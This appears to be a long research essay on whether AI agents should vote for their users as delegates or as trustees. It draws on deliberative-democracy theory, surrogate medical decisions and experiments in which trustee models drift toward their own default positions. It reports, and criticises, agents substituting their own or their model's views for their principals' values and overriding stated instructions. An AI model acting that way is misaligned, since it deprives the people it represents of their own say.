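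The comparison with a jury helps most with questions of fact. But a defendant doesn't need the jurors to speak for him or anyone else, and Lafont's complaint is about people who claim to speak for others. The Japanese poll can offer an absent citizen evidence about herself. If support for private accounts fell from 69% to 29%, at least 40 of every 69 initial supporters, or 58%, must have dropped the idea. Goodin suggests that an absent person should ignore the majority's final conclusion and look at how people who began with her opinion moved. An absent supporter would then have some reason to think that she would have changed her mind too, so relying on the result would not be blind by Lafont's definition.

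It is still a weak reason, since up to 42% of the initial supporters may have heard everything and kept their view. Whether 58% is enough for an agent to act on depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose it is three times as bad for Maria's agent to abandon a position she would have kept as to keep one she would have abandoned. If p is the probability that the debate would have changed her mind, the expected harm is 3 × (1 − p) from switching and p from keeping her position. These are equal at p = 0.75, so the agent should switch only above that. If the two mistakes were equally bad, it could switch at anything above 0.5.

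There are good grounds for treating two kinds of mistaken vote unequally: one that follows Maria's instructions, and one that goes against them because the agent guessed wrong about her. In the first case the mistake is hers, and she knew roughly what to expect, whereas in the second the agent has put its own opinion in place of hers.

Fishkin also has a more ambitious answer to Lafont. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a national holiday, Deliberation Day, on which the state would pay everyone to take part in local discussions like those of a deliberative poll. Almost nobody would then have to accept the conclusions of a discussion they had missed. Fishkin accepts that a poll of a few hundred people is second best, because it leaves out nearly everybody. Lafont, too, wants the public to do the learning. She would have a minority use an assembly's change of mind to reopen the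 public debate, as evidence that most people might come round to its view if they heard the arguments. An agent that told Maria about the rebates before voting would do the same thing on a very small scale.

### Deferring under certain conditions

The political scientists André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg defend a middle position. They would happily use an assembly's recommendations as a shortcut, but they say that how far people should rely on a recommendation depends on the kind of issue, how firm their own opinion is, whether the recommendation agrees with it, and how large the majority was. Someone with a tentative opinion can accept a recommendation that confirms it with 70% support. If 70% of the members oppose her view, she should look at other sources and at the assembly's arguments before accepting the recommendation. She should also look more closely if the members split 52 to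 48. People with no opinion on a technical question can rely on the assembly more heavily, while those with strong convictions will find its recommendation of little use.

Lafont finds most of this advice sensible but doesn't think it describes deference. A citizen who examines the arguments is making up her own mind, and one who hears her existing opinion confirmed is still voting for her own opinion. Lafont objects to passive citizens voting for a recommendation only because an assembly made it. She imagines that their support raises the vote for a policy from 65% to 80%. The public would look far more united than it was, which could be devastating for people campaigning against the policy. A council that counted the votes of AI representatives as public support would run the same risk. If a good speech moved thousands of agents at once, the council would record a surge in public support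 for the toll even though hardly any member of the public had thought about it that day.

Defenders of assemblies with binding powers go further and argue that the members are still ordinary people. People also become better informed by taking a class or joining a reading group, and nobody would call them an elite for it. The members will soon go home and live under the rules they have made, so they have a reason to stay in touch with everyone else. Every citizen had the same chance of selection. A woman who works in a factory can speak for other women in factories by describing her own working life, whether or not she means to. In the French Citizens' Convention, 65% of the members said they were not speaking only for themselves.

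In *A militant defence of democracy*, another set of replies, Lafont (2020) insists that members "represent only themselves", since they are free to say what they like and change their minds. They may feel responsible to one another, and this may improve the discussion, but it gives outsiders no reason to expect decisions that match their own values. Her argument doesn't depend on members becoming a different kind of person by learning about pensions, and her opponents are right that they don't. An absent citizen can regard the members as ordinary people and still not know whether she would have sided with the majority.

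Defenders also point out that a randomly chosen assembly can explain its decisions to the public. In ancient Athens, magistrates chosen by lot had to justify their conduct when their terms ended, and a modern assembly could publish its reasons and consult the public while still deliberating. This is a better answer to Lafont, because people who know the reasons can decide whether to accept them.

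### Do these replies help Maria's agent?

Lafont's main argument is weaker against an agent with a single principal than against an assembly. An assembly's few hundred members disagree with one another, so they can't all be like Maria, and she can't know which of them she would have sided with. Her agent needs to resemble only her, and it starts from her record. As long as it departs from her only in its beliefs about the facts, she has a reason to expect that she would reach the same conclusion.

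Lafont allows experts a similar role. In a pandemic, she says, doctors and economists can tell citizens what choices they face, but citizens have to decide which risks are worth taking. An agent that works out whether the rebates would reach low-paid commuters is acting like one of these experts and pursuing a priority that Maria set, but if it decides she should care less about those commuters, it is setting priorities itself.

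Fishkin's reply is much weaker when the members are software. The Japanese poll is evidence about Japanese people because its participants were Japanese and had their own retirements to worry about. If a thousand language models switched positions on private pensions, we would mainly learn about language models. The result would be evidence about people only if someone had compared such simulations with real discussions and found that their results usually agree.

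The size of the majority, which Bächtiger and Goldberg rely on, is also a poor guide when many of the agents run on the same model and share its mistakes. The other conditions apply well to AI agents. Maria's agent can reasonably form a view on a technical amendment she has never thought about, but if she has a firm opinion and the debate goes against it, the agent should be much slower to change its position.

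Little of the argument for having ordinary people as members applies to software. The agent doesn't drive over the bridge and won't have to pay the toll. The factory worker can notice during a discussion that a proposal would be impossible for someone on the night shift, but an agent can notice this only if Maria's file mentions night shifts or the model learned enough about them in training. However, the agent can explain its reasoning and tailor the explanation to one person. If it tells Maria, "You wanted to protect low-paid commuters, and the rebates would pay them back in full," she can check that reason against what she cares about.

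### Deciding for a patient

Doctors and courts face a version of this problem with one person instead of a public. When a patient can't make a decision about treatment, a surrogate has to make it, and the law has developed two standards for doing so. Under substituted judgment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the surrogate tries to work out what the patient would have wanted in the present circumstances if he had been able to decide. This standard is based on respect for the patient's autonomy. The best interests standard is based on the duty to do the patient good, so the surrogate considers what would be good for him.

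A patient may also have left an advance directive, which gives instructions for a time when he can no longer decide. On the usual view, the surrogate should first follow any directive, then try substituted judgment, and turn to best interests only when there is too little evidence of what the patient would have wanted or when he has never been able to make such decisions.

| Standard | What the surrogate asks | What Maria's agent would ask | Vote on the toll |
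|---|---|---|---|
| Advance directive | What did the patient tell us to do? | What did Maria tell me to do? | Against |
| Substituted judgment | What would the patient have chosen in these circumstances? | What would Maria choose, given her values and the evidence on rebates? | For, if the evidence is sound |
| Best interests | What would be good for the patient? | What would be good for Maria? | Depends on what a quicker crossing is worth to her |

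Substituted judgment is the closest thing in law to speaking for a better-informed Maria. The surrogate can use facts the patient never knew, such as what the surgeon has just found, but must apply the patient's own values. Under the best-interests standard, Maria's agent might consider only her comfort and bank balance, and so ignore the people for whose sake she opposed the toll. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that courts have tended to use a generic idea of interests, such as freedom from pain, but that on any reasonable theory, much of what is good for a person consists in succeeding at what she cares about. If so, Maria's best interests include how low-paid commuters fare, and the two standards differ less.

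The usual order also gives trustees a reason for caution, because surrogates fall back on best interests only when they know too little about the patient to do anything else. An agent that has interviewed Maria and can read her past votes knows more than that.

### Margo and her earlier self

The order becomes controversial when a patient's wishes change. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, retells the best-known case. As a medical student, Andrew Firlik got to know Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no apparent order. He thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever met. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo had signed a directive years earlier refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia, and that she now needs such treatment.

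Dworkin would follow the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a piece of music, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life go well as a whole. Margo still has plenty of experiential interests. But he thinks she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so the last view she formed still stands. A critical interest can outlast the person's awareness of it. If a sailor loved his wooden boat, it makes sense to look after the boat for his sake even when he is dead.

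He also argues that we respect people's choices because they are entitled to live by their own sense of what matters, not because they know best what is good for them, since many smokers plainly don't. Margo last exercised her ability to live that way when she made the directive, so both respect for her autonomy and concern for her good favour following it.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees. She argues that a surrogate must do what is best for the patient as she is now, and this patient enjoys her life. The patient's interests depend on her current physical and mental capacities. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) quotes Dresser's remark that it is "nonsense" to say that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many patients with severe impairments. Dresser also argues that dementia may change someone's psychology so much that a different individual now exists,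 and that one person's instructions have no authority over another's life.

Some philosophers would give the later Margo a say without denying that she is the same person. Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people with fairly advanced dementia still value things, meaning they think it would be a mistake to stop caring about them. They may need help to act on these values, which a surrogate can provide. Carter argues that surrogates should always look for what a patient would authentically prefer given her present dispositions, and that in a case as simple as Margo's they should overrule the directive.

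Franklin-Hall asks when a new outlook counts as a revision of the old one, which bears more directly on Maria's agent. In one of his cases, Ms. Bell, who always wanted to keep her heirlooms in the family, now has dementia and happily gives them away to neighbours. If she still understood why the heirlooms had mattered to her and had changed her mind, her new view would replace the old one. But if the disease has left her unable to understand the old value, she hasn't revised it, and it still has some bearing on what is good for her, as does the joy she gets from giving.

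By this standard, an agent that comes to care less about fairness has not revised Maria's values, even if it understands the old value perfectly and can defend the change well. The value belongs to Maria, and she hasn't reconsidered it. Even the later Margo has a better claim than the agent, because she is arguably the same person as the woman who signed the directive.

### The young Russian

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a change of mind without the losses of dementia, which make it tempting to side with the earlier self. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to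 consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man who asks as only a corrupted later self.

In middle age he does ask. Ordinarily, the person who received a promise can release the other party from it. But Parfit thinks the wife might reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man, that only he could release her, and that he is no longer there to do it. She might therefore feel that helping her husband now would betray the man she married.

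The middle-aged Russian is as competent as he ever was. If he still understands his old ideals and can say why he gave them up, his new outlook counts as a genuine revision by Franklin-Hall's test, although that test concerns what is good for a person, not who can release whom from a promise. If he read widely and concluded that small farms lead to famine, he has learned something that his younger self would have wanted to know. But he may merely have grown used to being rich, which is exactly the change that the young man predicted and took precautions against while he could still weigh what he would give up.

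An earlier self has the strongest claim when it foresaw a particular change, judged that it would be for the worse, and arranged for someone to resist it. It also has a good claim when the later self can no longer understand what it has given up. Even then, how much the later self will lose matters. Margo's loss will be greater than the older Russian's, because she will die and he will only lose his estates. Jaworska argues that an interest as vital as survival can outweigh an earlier wish for a coherent life story, and the Russian's wife can keep her promise without denying this.

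Maria could make an arrangement like the Russian's by telling her agent, "I always give in to a good speaker, so if I message you from the public gallery and ask you to support the toll, don't do it until the next morning." That request would give the agent a reason to resist her later instruction. Without such a request, it should follow whatever she said last, because people often change their minds and loyalty to them doesn't mean holding them to their first opinion.

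But in Parfit's case, the husband changes his mind while his wife, who acts for him, does not. The roles are reversed in the council chamber, where Maria's agent is the one that changes. If the wife had come to think like a landowner herself and revoked the document on her own initiative, nobody would say she was speaking for her husband, either as a young man or as an older one.

### Maria can still be asked

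The medical cases and Parfit's all involve someone nobody can consult. Doctors can't ask the earlier Margo whether she would have signed the directive if she had known how happy she would be. The young Russian can't talk to his older self. Surrogates have to rely on their best reconstruction of what the person would say, and they never find out whether it was right.

Maria is alive and competent, and she will be home by seven. In medical terms, she is most like a patient under anaesthetic who will wake in a few hours. If the surgeon finds a second problem that can safely wait, it makes sense to close the wound and talk to the patient when she wakes. Surrogates reconstruct a patient's wishes for decisions that can't wait. Likewise, the agent should first ask whether the council could vote next week. If it could, the agent can tell Maria what it has learned and ask what she wants, rather than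 guess. Her approval before the vote would also remove any doubt about whom the agent was speaking for.

When the vote can't be delayed, the agent has to predict Maria's answer, but it can check the prediction afterwards. Margo's surrogate gets one decision and no feedback, while Maria's agent may cast dozens of votes a year. After each vote on which it departed from her stated position, it could show her the main evidence from both sides and ask how she would have voted.

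The agent should ask Maria for her view before telling her how it voted, since people tend to defend a vote already cast in their name. Someone on the losing side should help write the summary, since the agent's wording could sway her. If she agrees with 17 of the 20 departures from her instructions, the agent has some evidence that it can tell what she would think, and its 85% success rate would be above the 75% threshold in the earlier example. If she agrees with only 10, it would have done better to follow her instructions.

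## What happens when language models vote as delegates and as trustees?

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had four language models vote on the same proposals for the same 100 invented American voters, once as delegates and once as trustees. On issues where experts agree, the trustees usually voted more like the experts than the delegates did. When experts disagree, the trustees moved towards the model default, which is the position a model takes when it represents nobody. The final version of the paper was published in March 2026 in the proceedings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

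### The voters, the policies and the prompts

OpenAI's GPT-4o generated demographic details and a biography for each of the 100 voters. There were 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. One voter, Carlos Ramirez, is a 29-year-old manager at a technology firm who volunteers at his church and cares about immigration reform.

The votes covered 15 policy topics. Ten were contested, including immigration, abortion and the minimum wage. Experts largely agree on the other five, which were carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in drinking water and childhood vaccination. Each topic appeared as two opposing statements, which makes it possible to detect a model that tends to answer yes regardless of the statement.

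The researchers tested GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku. To find a model's default, they gave it no profile and asked whether the policy would benefit society as a whole. As a delegate, the model predicted how a particular person would vote, and the researchers tried five wordings of that prompt. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how good it would be for the person if the proposal passed and if it failed, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. The researchers used two formulas, with three prompts for each.

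### Two formulas for a trustee

The first formula uses a score for each of six five-year periods, covering 30 years. If y₀ is the person's score for the first five years after a yes, y₁ the score for the next five, and so on, the value of a yes is

U(yes) = y₀ + d·y₁ + d²·y₂ + d³·y₃ + d⁴·y₄ + d⁵·y₅

The same formula gives U(no), the value of a no vote, and the trustee votes yes if U(yes) is larger. The discount factor d lies between 0, where only the first five years matter, and 1, where the distant future counts as much as the present. Suppose a toll would leave Maria 20 points worse off in the first five years and 10 points better off in each later period. The trustee votes for the toll if d is above about 0.71.

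The second formula needs only a short-term score S and a long-term score L for each option:

U = w·S + (1 − w)·L

Here w is the weight on the short term. Suppose the short-term scores are 40 for yes and 60 for no, and the long-term scores are 70 for yes and 50 for no. Then U(yes) = 40w + 70(1 − w) = 70 − 30w, and U(no) = 60w + 50(1 − w) = 50 + 10w. These are equal at w = 0.5, and the vote is yes when w is below 0.5. Fulay and colleagues call both weights α, although a high α means patience in the first formula and impatience in the second.

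The weight given to short-term versus long-term outcomes doesn't always change the trustee's vote. One invented voter, Margaret Thompson, is a staunch Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. As her delegate, GPT-4o voted against a government pension for everyone over 65, because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scored yes at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, and no at 50 and 40, so it votes yes at any weight. The two votes differ because the trustee mainly considered what the pension would do for her finances, and considered her view of what governments should do much less.

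### Drift towards the model default

On contested policies, all four models agreed with their own default positions more often as trustees that gave most weight to the long term than as delegates. Those default positions leaned liberal, and the change varied widely across groups of voters.

| Votes on contested policies | Delegate agrees with default | Trustee agrees with default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
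| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles | 19% | 62% |
| Independent profiles | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Averaged over the models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The gap between Democratic and Republican profiles in agreement with the defaults shrank from 73 percentage points to 24. Given the number of profiles in each party, the Republican profiles account for the whole net rise in agreement. Their agreement had more room to rise, since the delegates for Democrats already agreed with the defaults almost every time. But an assembly of these trustees would have lost most of its partisan disagreement without anyone persuading Republicans to change their views.

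There were exceptions. Claude Sonnet opposed raising the minimum wage by default, but it agreed with that default only 28% of the time as a trustee, down from 36% as a delegate. It also moved away from its default on whether employers and colleges may consider race and gender.

On the policies with expert consensus, agreement with the experts rose by 17 points for Claude Sonnet and by 4 for Claude Haiku. Across the models, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Agreement with experts rose from 68% to 87% for Republican profiles and from 79% to 88% for low-income profiles.

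On average, GPT-4o mini was less aligned with experts as a trustee than as a delegate, because it mostly found benefits in whatever was proposed. It voted to raise tariffs in 97% of cases and to keep them low in 100%, and it likewise voted for both banning and allowing genetically modified food. Its votes on contested policies seem to have shifted toward yes in a similar way. Agreement with its default answer rose on all 11 statements where the default was yes, but fell on at least eight of the nine where it was no.

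GPT-4o's drift is harder to explain away because its support for universal healthcare rose from 65% to 100%, while its rejection of the opposite statement also rose, from 65% to 95%.

### What the experiment leaves open

Trustees may have agreed with experts more often because they drifted towards the models' defaults. On the consensus policies, those defaults matched the experts on every statement but one, so a trustee that voted its default would have looked well informed. To tell whether a trustee is using evidence or voting its default, researchers would need policies on which the default is wrong and the trustee has good evidence.

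Expert agreement is also a poor stand-in for a person's interest. Economists favour free trade for its effects on the whole economy, but it could still hurt a steelworker whose plant depends on a tariff. A trustee that voted for the tariff on his behalf might be serving him well, but the study would count that vote as departing from expert consensus.

The voters are invented, so nobody can check whether the delegates predicted their views correctly or whether the trustees served their interests. GPT-4o wrote the biographies and also voted on the basis of them. A biography that mentions a party may lead a model to vote by stereotype. If so, the 19% starting point for Republicans is too low, and part of their shift is an artefact of the stereotyping.

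The trustee in the study also differs from Maria's agent. It estimates welfare, much as a surrogate does under the best-interests standard, and is given no arguments. Maria's agent would keep her concern for low-paid commuters and use the council's evidence only to correct her forecast. Such an agent might drift less, because Maria's values would limit how the evidence could change its vote. Fulay and colleagues could have tested this with a third role, in which the model is given a person's values and new evidence and predicts how the person would vote after considering that evidence.

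The models are several generations old. The larger model from each company changed its votes on contested policies more than the smaller one, by 15 points versus 13 for Claude, and 20 versus about 10 for GPT. If that pattern has continued, current models would change their votes even more, but they may also be better at separating a person's values from their own defaults. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on newer models or real people, although the original cost only about $500.

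### How well do delegates predict real people?

The closest tests on real people test language models only as delegates. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open model Llama 3.1 8B predict how respondents to a long-running American election survey had voted for president in 2012, 2016 and 2020. For 2020, both models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly. Claude's estimate of the overall vote share was off by 3.1 points, and Llama's was off by 1.4.

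The errors for some groups were much larger. Claude underestimated men's support for the Democrat by 8.5 to 10.6 points in every election and overestimated women's, so its predicted gap between men and women was about three times the real one. Both models overestimated Democratic support among Native American voters in 2020 by more than 13 points, though the survey included only 89 of them.

Asking again didn't help, because Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for over 99% of voters. Asking for fairness didn't help either. When Qi and colleagues told Claude not to under-represent the preferences of a voter's racial or ethnic community, its error for Native Americans in 2020 roughly doubled, from 12.4 points to 25.8. Leaving gender out of the profile cut Claude's largest gender error by 42%. But leaving out race made the average error across racial groups about 40% larger for both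 models, so a developer can't just delete every demographic detail.

A delegate can also treat groups unequally. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis on software that predicts citizens' policy preferences, reports higher accuracy for participants who were younger, liberal or college-educated. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, the trustee's drift was largest for Republican and low-income profiles, so conservatives may be at a disadvantage with either role.

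Even an agent trained by its principal, rather than given only a demographic profile, can often vote differently from that person. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a class in which 30 Stanford students trained agents to vote for them on ten real shareholder proposals. The students had already voted on the proposals themselves, without knowing that their votes would later be used to test the agents. The agents matched 62% of those votes, when guessing would have matched about half.

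Two agents got all ten right. One student had asked her agent for the questions it predicted she would find hardest, and the other had told his agent to challenge his answers. With 30 agents and only ten proposals, luck may have helped, but both methods made the agent seek information it didn't yet have.

Some students also found that they had no opinion to pass on. Sometimes Claude wrote down a principle that felt right once they saw it, and at other times they felt they were letting Claude think for them. The class compared this with Burke's defence of a representative's judgment. If a principal hasn't made up her mind, her delegate has no opinion to follow, so it has to act as a trustee, ask her, or abstain.

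### One voter with many votes

If thousands of trustees run on one model and drift towards its default, that default begins to sway thousands of votes in the same direction. Fulay and colleagues warn that widespread use of trustees could concentrate power in the companies that provide the models.

A rough calculation shows how much power this could give a model's developer. Suppose a trustee casts some share of its ballots for the model's default and the rest as a delegate would. GPT-4o agreed with its default 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee, which implies a share of 54%, since 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.63 = 0.83. For Claude Sonnet the share would be about 35%. Now suppose delegates would give a policy 63% support, and OpenAI retrains GPT-4o so that its default switches from yes to no. If the new default pulls votes as strongly as the old one did, support among trustees drops from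 83% to 0.46 × 0.63, or 29%, even though no citizen has changed their mind. Real trustees don't divide their ballots so neatly, but a company could change the result by retraining its model, without tampering with any votes.

Using several models would help less than it seems. The four models in the study came from two companies but had the same default on 16 of the 20 contested statements. On Habermolt, the site where agents write opinions for their users, Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions in a discussion were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average was 0.745 for opinions that the site's own agents wrote without consulting their users, and 0.747 for opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models.

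Those agents had instructions to express their users' views, so the problem isn't limited to trustees. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer user profiles didn't make opinions more distinctive. Opinions based on an interview about the topic did seem more distinctive, with a lower average similarity of 0.649, but there were only 33 of them. When an agent has little information about its principal's view on a question, it probably fills the gap from the model's training, whether it acts as a delegate or a trustee.

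The model an agent runs on can also affect how much its principal gets out of a discussion. In simulated budget debates, Anthis and colleagues found that agents running on Claude Opus 5 moved the final budget closer to their principals' wishes than agents on any of the four rival models did, and those on Mistral Large had the least influence. Unlike the drift, this power helps the principal, but people who can't choose or afford the stronger model have less say.

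Defenders of trustees can reply that delegates reproduce people's errors. If most voters wrongly believe that a vaccine is dangerous, a perfect assembly of delegates will vote against it. When voters' mistakes all come from the same rumour, they can be as closely correlated as those of a single model. People also make mistakes when they describe what they want. In the experiment with lotteries, *Should I State or Should I Show?* found that as few as two observed choices predicted a person's later choices as well as a written prompt did, and that people often picked the less accurate way to instruct their agent.

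The reply is convincing for vaccines, where there is a mistake to correct. It is much less convincing for immigration or universal pensions, where a Republican who disagrees with GPT-4o hasn't necessarily misunderstood anything. Those are the policies on which Fulay and colleagues measured the drift. A delegate's errors are also easier to find than a trustee's. Qi and colleagues could compare each predicted vote with the one a real person reported. When a trustee votes against its principal's wishes, it may be wrong about her interests or may know better, and we can't tell which from her own vote.

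### Which role do people prefer?

Fulay and colleagues leave to future research whether people would endorse a trustee once they understood the trade-off. The evidence so far is indirect. When Anthis and colleagues varied how cooperative the agents were, participants whose agents were less cooperative and pushed harder for their preferences were keener than average on having an agent instead of speaking for themselves. One participant with a more accommodating agent complained that the agent was "steamrolled".

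This suggests that people dislike an agent that gives way too easily, but it doesn't show that they want a delegate, because a trustee can be stubborn too, as Burke was with his constituents in Bristol.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates the decision an AI adviser recommends from the reasons it gives. When participants compared advice side by side, they favoured an adviser that shared their values but recommended a different decision over one that matched them on both, choosing it 8.3% more often. When they later had to pick an adviser for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards advisers whose decisions had fitted their values. People may enjoy a well-reasoned challenge when they can ignore it, but care more about getting the decision they want when they have to rely on the adviser.

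Surveys about AI agents in general find that people want the final say over what agents do. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a deliberative poll, according to Stanford CDDRL, a research centre on democracy. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were wary of using agents for risky medical or financial tasks, but more open to autonomous agents if users had controls such as final approval. Survey respondents in the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* preferred agents that ask before acting, even if they are slower.

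Someone who wants final approval could still prefer either a delegate or a trustee. Maria might want a trustee to study the toll and recommend a vote, as long as it submits nothing to the council until she agrees.

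## Do language models change position because of the arguments they hear?

Suppose Maria's agent recommends the toll after the council's debate. The evidence about rebates may have persuaded the agent. But it may have misread Maria from the start, or it may have drifted towards the toll while writing its own speeches and would have done so even if nobody else had spoken. The transcript could look much the same in all three cases.

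### How closely does an agent match its principal beforehand?

An agent must start with an accurate picture of Maria's views before it can revise them as she might. In the best-known attempt to model individuals, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, Park, Zou and colleagues built agents from interviews with 1,052 people and had the agents answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. People don't always give the same answers twice, so the score divides the agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency two weeks later. If Maria repeats 80% of her answers and her agent predicts 66% of them, the agent scores about 0.83. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports the same score for the agents built from interviews alone. Adding survey answers raised it to 0.86, while agents given only people's demographics scored 0.74.

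Another project, Twin-2K-500, collected more than 500 answers from each participant. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the project's agents were 71.7% accurate on new questions, which is 87.7% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked again.

These high scores may overstate how well agents know the individuals they stand in for, because an agent can get many answers right just by knowing how people in general reply. If nearly everyone says honesty matters a great deal, an agent that predicts the same for Maria will probably be right without knowing anything about her. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared language models with a rule that predicts the average answer for everybody. The rule scored higher on all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale.

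In one of those datasets, people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, so Ahn and colleagues could separate lasting differences between people from noise. About 61% of the variation around the average answer was lasting. Most of this lasting variation was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. The model captured about a tenth of this question-specific part, whereas people's own earlier answers captured 58%. Training models on human answers made them worse at capturing it. The model captured about a quarter of the question-specific part on ten questions about support for policies, which is the most encouraging result for political agents, and almost none on the other questions.

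Giving agents more information about a person can improve their accuracy very little. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), agents with a person's full survey record were 74.8% accurate, compared with 74.6% for agents with only demographics and 62.9% for random answers. The full record did help the agents tell people apart. Choosing the relevant parts of the record may help more. With one small model, *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) replaced the full record with a learned selection of evidence relevant to each question, and exact matches rose from 57.3% to 62.3%.

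Interviews can also miss what a representative most needs to know. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas that set one value or obligation against another. GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of their answers correctly from the full transcripts and 39.2% without any information about them. Always guessing the most popular answer would have scored 40.7%. For 85% of the errors that a second model examined, the transcript contained nothing that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. The transcripts did make it easier to guess people's personality types. An agent that has interviewed Maria about her life may be able to predict that she is warm and cautious, but not how she would trade fairness against traffic.

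Past choices on similar questions are probably a better guide. In a Brazilian experiment described in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, volunteers chose between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. Models trained on some of these choices predicted the rest more accurately than a rule that assumes people always back proposals from the candidate on their side of politics.

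Maria's impression of her agent is weak evidence that it represents her accurately. Participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues generally agreed that their agents had represented their opinions accurately. But in the lottery experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, only 56% of people picked the more accurate of two agents to choose for them, which was not significantly better than guessing.

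### What happens when agents can't hear one another?

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Chaemin Jang and colleagues tested whether agents in a debate respond to each other. They used six language models and 640 invented Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region. The agents considered eight policy questions from national surveys, each with two opposing positions. Before any discussion, the models' answers differed from the Korean public's by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points. For example, every persona on the main model, GPT-6-sol, preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave payments, but only 61% of the public did.

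Each debate had six agents, three on each side. Each agent read everything said so far and spoke once a round for three rounds. Before the debate and after each round, the researchers privately asked each agent which position it was closer to.

Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides. On six of the seven questions that had enough personas on both sides, the even split became a clear majority. The debates also seemed good by two measures. Agents replied to one another more often as the rounds went on, and the average number of reasons each had given rose from 2.3 in its first speech to 4.1 by the end.

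Jang and colleagues then ran the rooms again, but showed each agent only its own speeches. For five of the six models, the agents' final positions were split nearly the same way as when they had debated. On whether the environment should come before economic growth, GPT-6-sol's rooms started with three agents on each side. By the end, an average of 5.7 of the six agents chose the environment, both when they debated and when each wrote alone.

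Totals could match even if different agents had changed sides, so the researchers also compared individual answers. Two runs of the solitary version differed somewhat by chance. The debates differed from the solitary version by 4.6 percentage points more than that, so hearing the others changed roughly one in twenty of GPT-6-sol's final answers. Most of this effect came from a question about whether to rely on penalties or voluntary efforts to protect the environment. It was the only question on which GPT-6-sol's personas had been fairly evenly divided.

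Arguments may still have played a part. All the agents in a room run on the same model, so an agent writing alone may come up with the arguments its neighbours would have made and find them convincing. Writing the speeches clearly matters in some way, because when the researchers only asked the question again, 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers changed but the rooms stayed close to an even split. Jang and colleagues don't settle whether the agents persuaded themselves, stayed consistent with what they had written or reacted to having more text in front of them.

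The debates followed a method used by Amir Taubenfeld and colleagues in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024). They found that agents playing political partisans drifted towards the underlying model's own stance, whatever their persona. The Korean rooms also drifted to a shared endpoint. On six of seven questions, GPT-6-sol's rooms ended close together whether they started evenly split or unanimous for either side.

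But the agents didn't always end up at their model's default position. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol almost never put adapting to climate change ahead of switching to cleaner energy, yet its rooms that started evenly split ended with nearly all six agents choosing adaptation. The rooms also ended on the opposite side from the default on a second climate question. An agent can therefore drift a long way without moving towards its model's default, and a developer who checks only for movement in that direction would miss it.

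Far fewer agents changed sides when the prompt for their first speech included a sentence saying which side they supported. The share that changed sides fell from 48% to zero for GPT-6-sol, and from between 40% and 49% to between 1% and 15% for the other five models. The sentence seems to work through the agent's own speeches, because when the researchers hid those speeches before asking for a final answer, between 14% and 65% of agents changed sides, depending on the model.

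Maria could therefore keep her agent opposed to the toll by stating in its prompt that she opposes it. But that statement might also stop the agent from responding to good evidence about rebates. Debates in which nobody changed sides scored as well as the others on nearly every measure of discussion quality, so Maria couldn't tell from the transcript whether her agent was open to persuasion.

### The nuclear reactor poll

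Jang and colleagues compared simulated debates with a real one, the 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on the halted construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For each model, they built 498 agents from the records of real respondents, with their age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six.

The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction, counting only those who took a side.

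| | Before any information | After reading | After debating | After writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
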